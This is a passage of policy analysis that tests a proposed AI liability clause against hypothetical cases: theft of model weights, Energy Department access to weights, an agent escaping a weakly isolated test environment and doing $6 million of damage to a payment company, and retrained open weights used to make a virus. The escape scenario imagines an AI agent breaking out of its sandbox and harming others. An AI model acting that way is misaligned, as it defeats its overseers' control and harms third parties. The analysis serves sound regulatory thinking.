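Suppose a developer lets 400 employees copy the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Restricting and monitoring access would cost $30 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If one theft in 20 led to a $20 billion attack on the power grid, the restrictions would prevent an expected $40 million of damage a year, so reasonable care requires them.

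The clause handles this case well. Securing a model is one of the decisions it covers, theft is an obvious danger, and it protects the grid's customers even if they don't use the model. An official could also act before any theft, because the clause applies when risk increases. The developer's duties after the weights are stolen are less clear. The word "mitigate" probably requires some kind of warning, but a fixed deadline for telling the government would give utilities a better chance to repair the flaws the model can find.

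Government testing could make theft more likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that Title VI of Blackburn's bill would make developers give the Energy Department their model weights on request before deployment. It cites 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014, and a breach by Russian intelligence in 2020. If Congress combined that requirement with the clause, the model could be stolen from the department even if the developer secured its own copy perfectly. Officials could avoid this problem by testing the model on the developer's computers.

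The clause works less well when an agent escapes its test environment. Suppose an agent gets out through a misconfigured connection, enters a payment company's servers and does $6 million of damage before engineers stop it. After the Hugging Face breach, the developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable, and the clause covers its decision to run the test with weak isolation. But the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. Baker Botts points out that no incident in the leading laboratories' recent reports caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths.

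An official would therefore have to show that the same weakness could have led to a listed harm. That would be plausible if the agent could have copied itself to outside computers or reached a power company, but much less plausible if it had one stolen password and an hour of computing time. The payment company would have to rely on ordinary negligence law to recover its $6 million.

A separate rule on isolation and reporting that applied to every break-out, regardless of the damage, would fill most of this gap. Regulators could then require repairs after a $6 million accident without arguing about a hypothetical catastrophe. According to Crowell & Moring, a policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over agents.

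Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in 2028 after tests suggest it gives amateurs little help with biology. Eighteen months later, a group trains the model further on laboratory manuals, connects it to a new design tool and makes a virus that kills 300 people.

If the developer had tested only the version it published, it would probably be in breach, because people commonly retrain open models and a careful developer would have tried doing so itself. If it had paid specialists $2 million to retrain the model for this purpose and they had failed, it would have a strong argument that it took reasonable care, and officials would have no ground under the clause for penalising it.

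The developer can't withdraw the weights when evidence of harm or danger arrives, so nearly everything depends on whether it was right to publish them. Officials would need advance notice of the release, perhaps 30 days, and the tests would need a safety margin for tools that don't exist yet. That margin is very hard to set. If developers had to allow for five years of progress in biology software, they might not be able to publish any capable model, but a margin of a few months would have been too short to cover the attack in this example.
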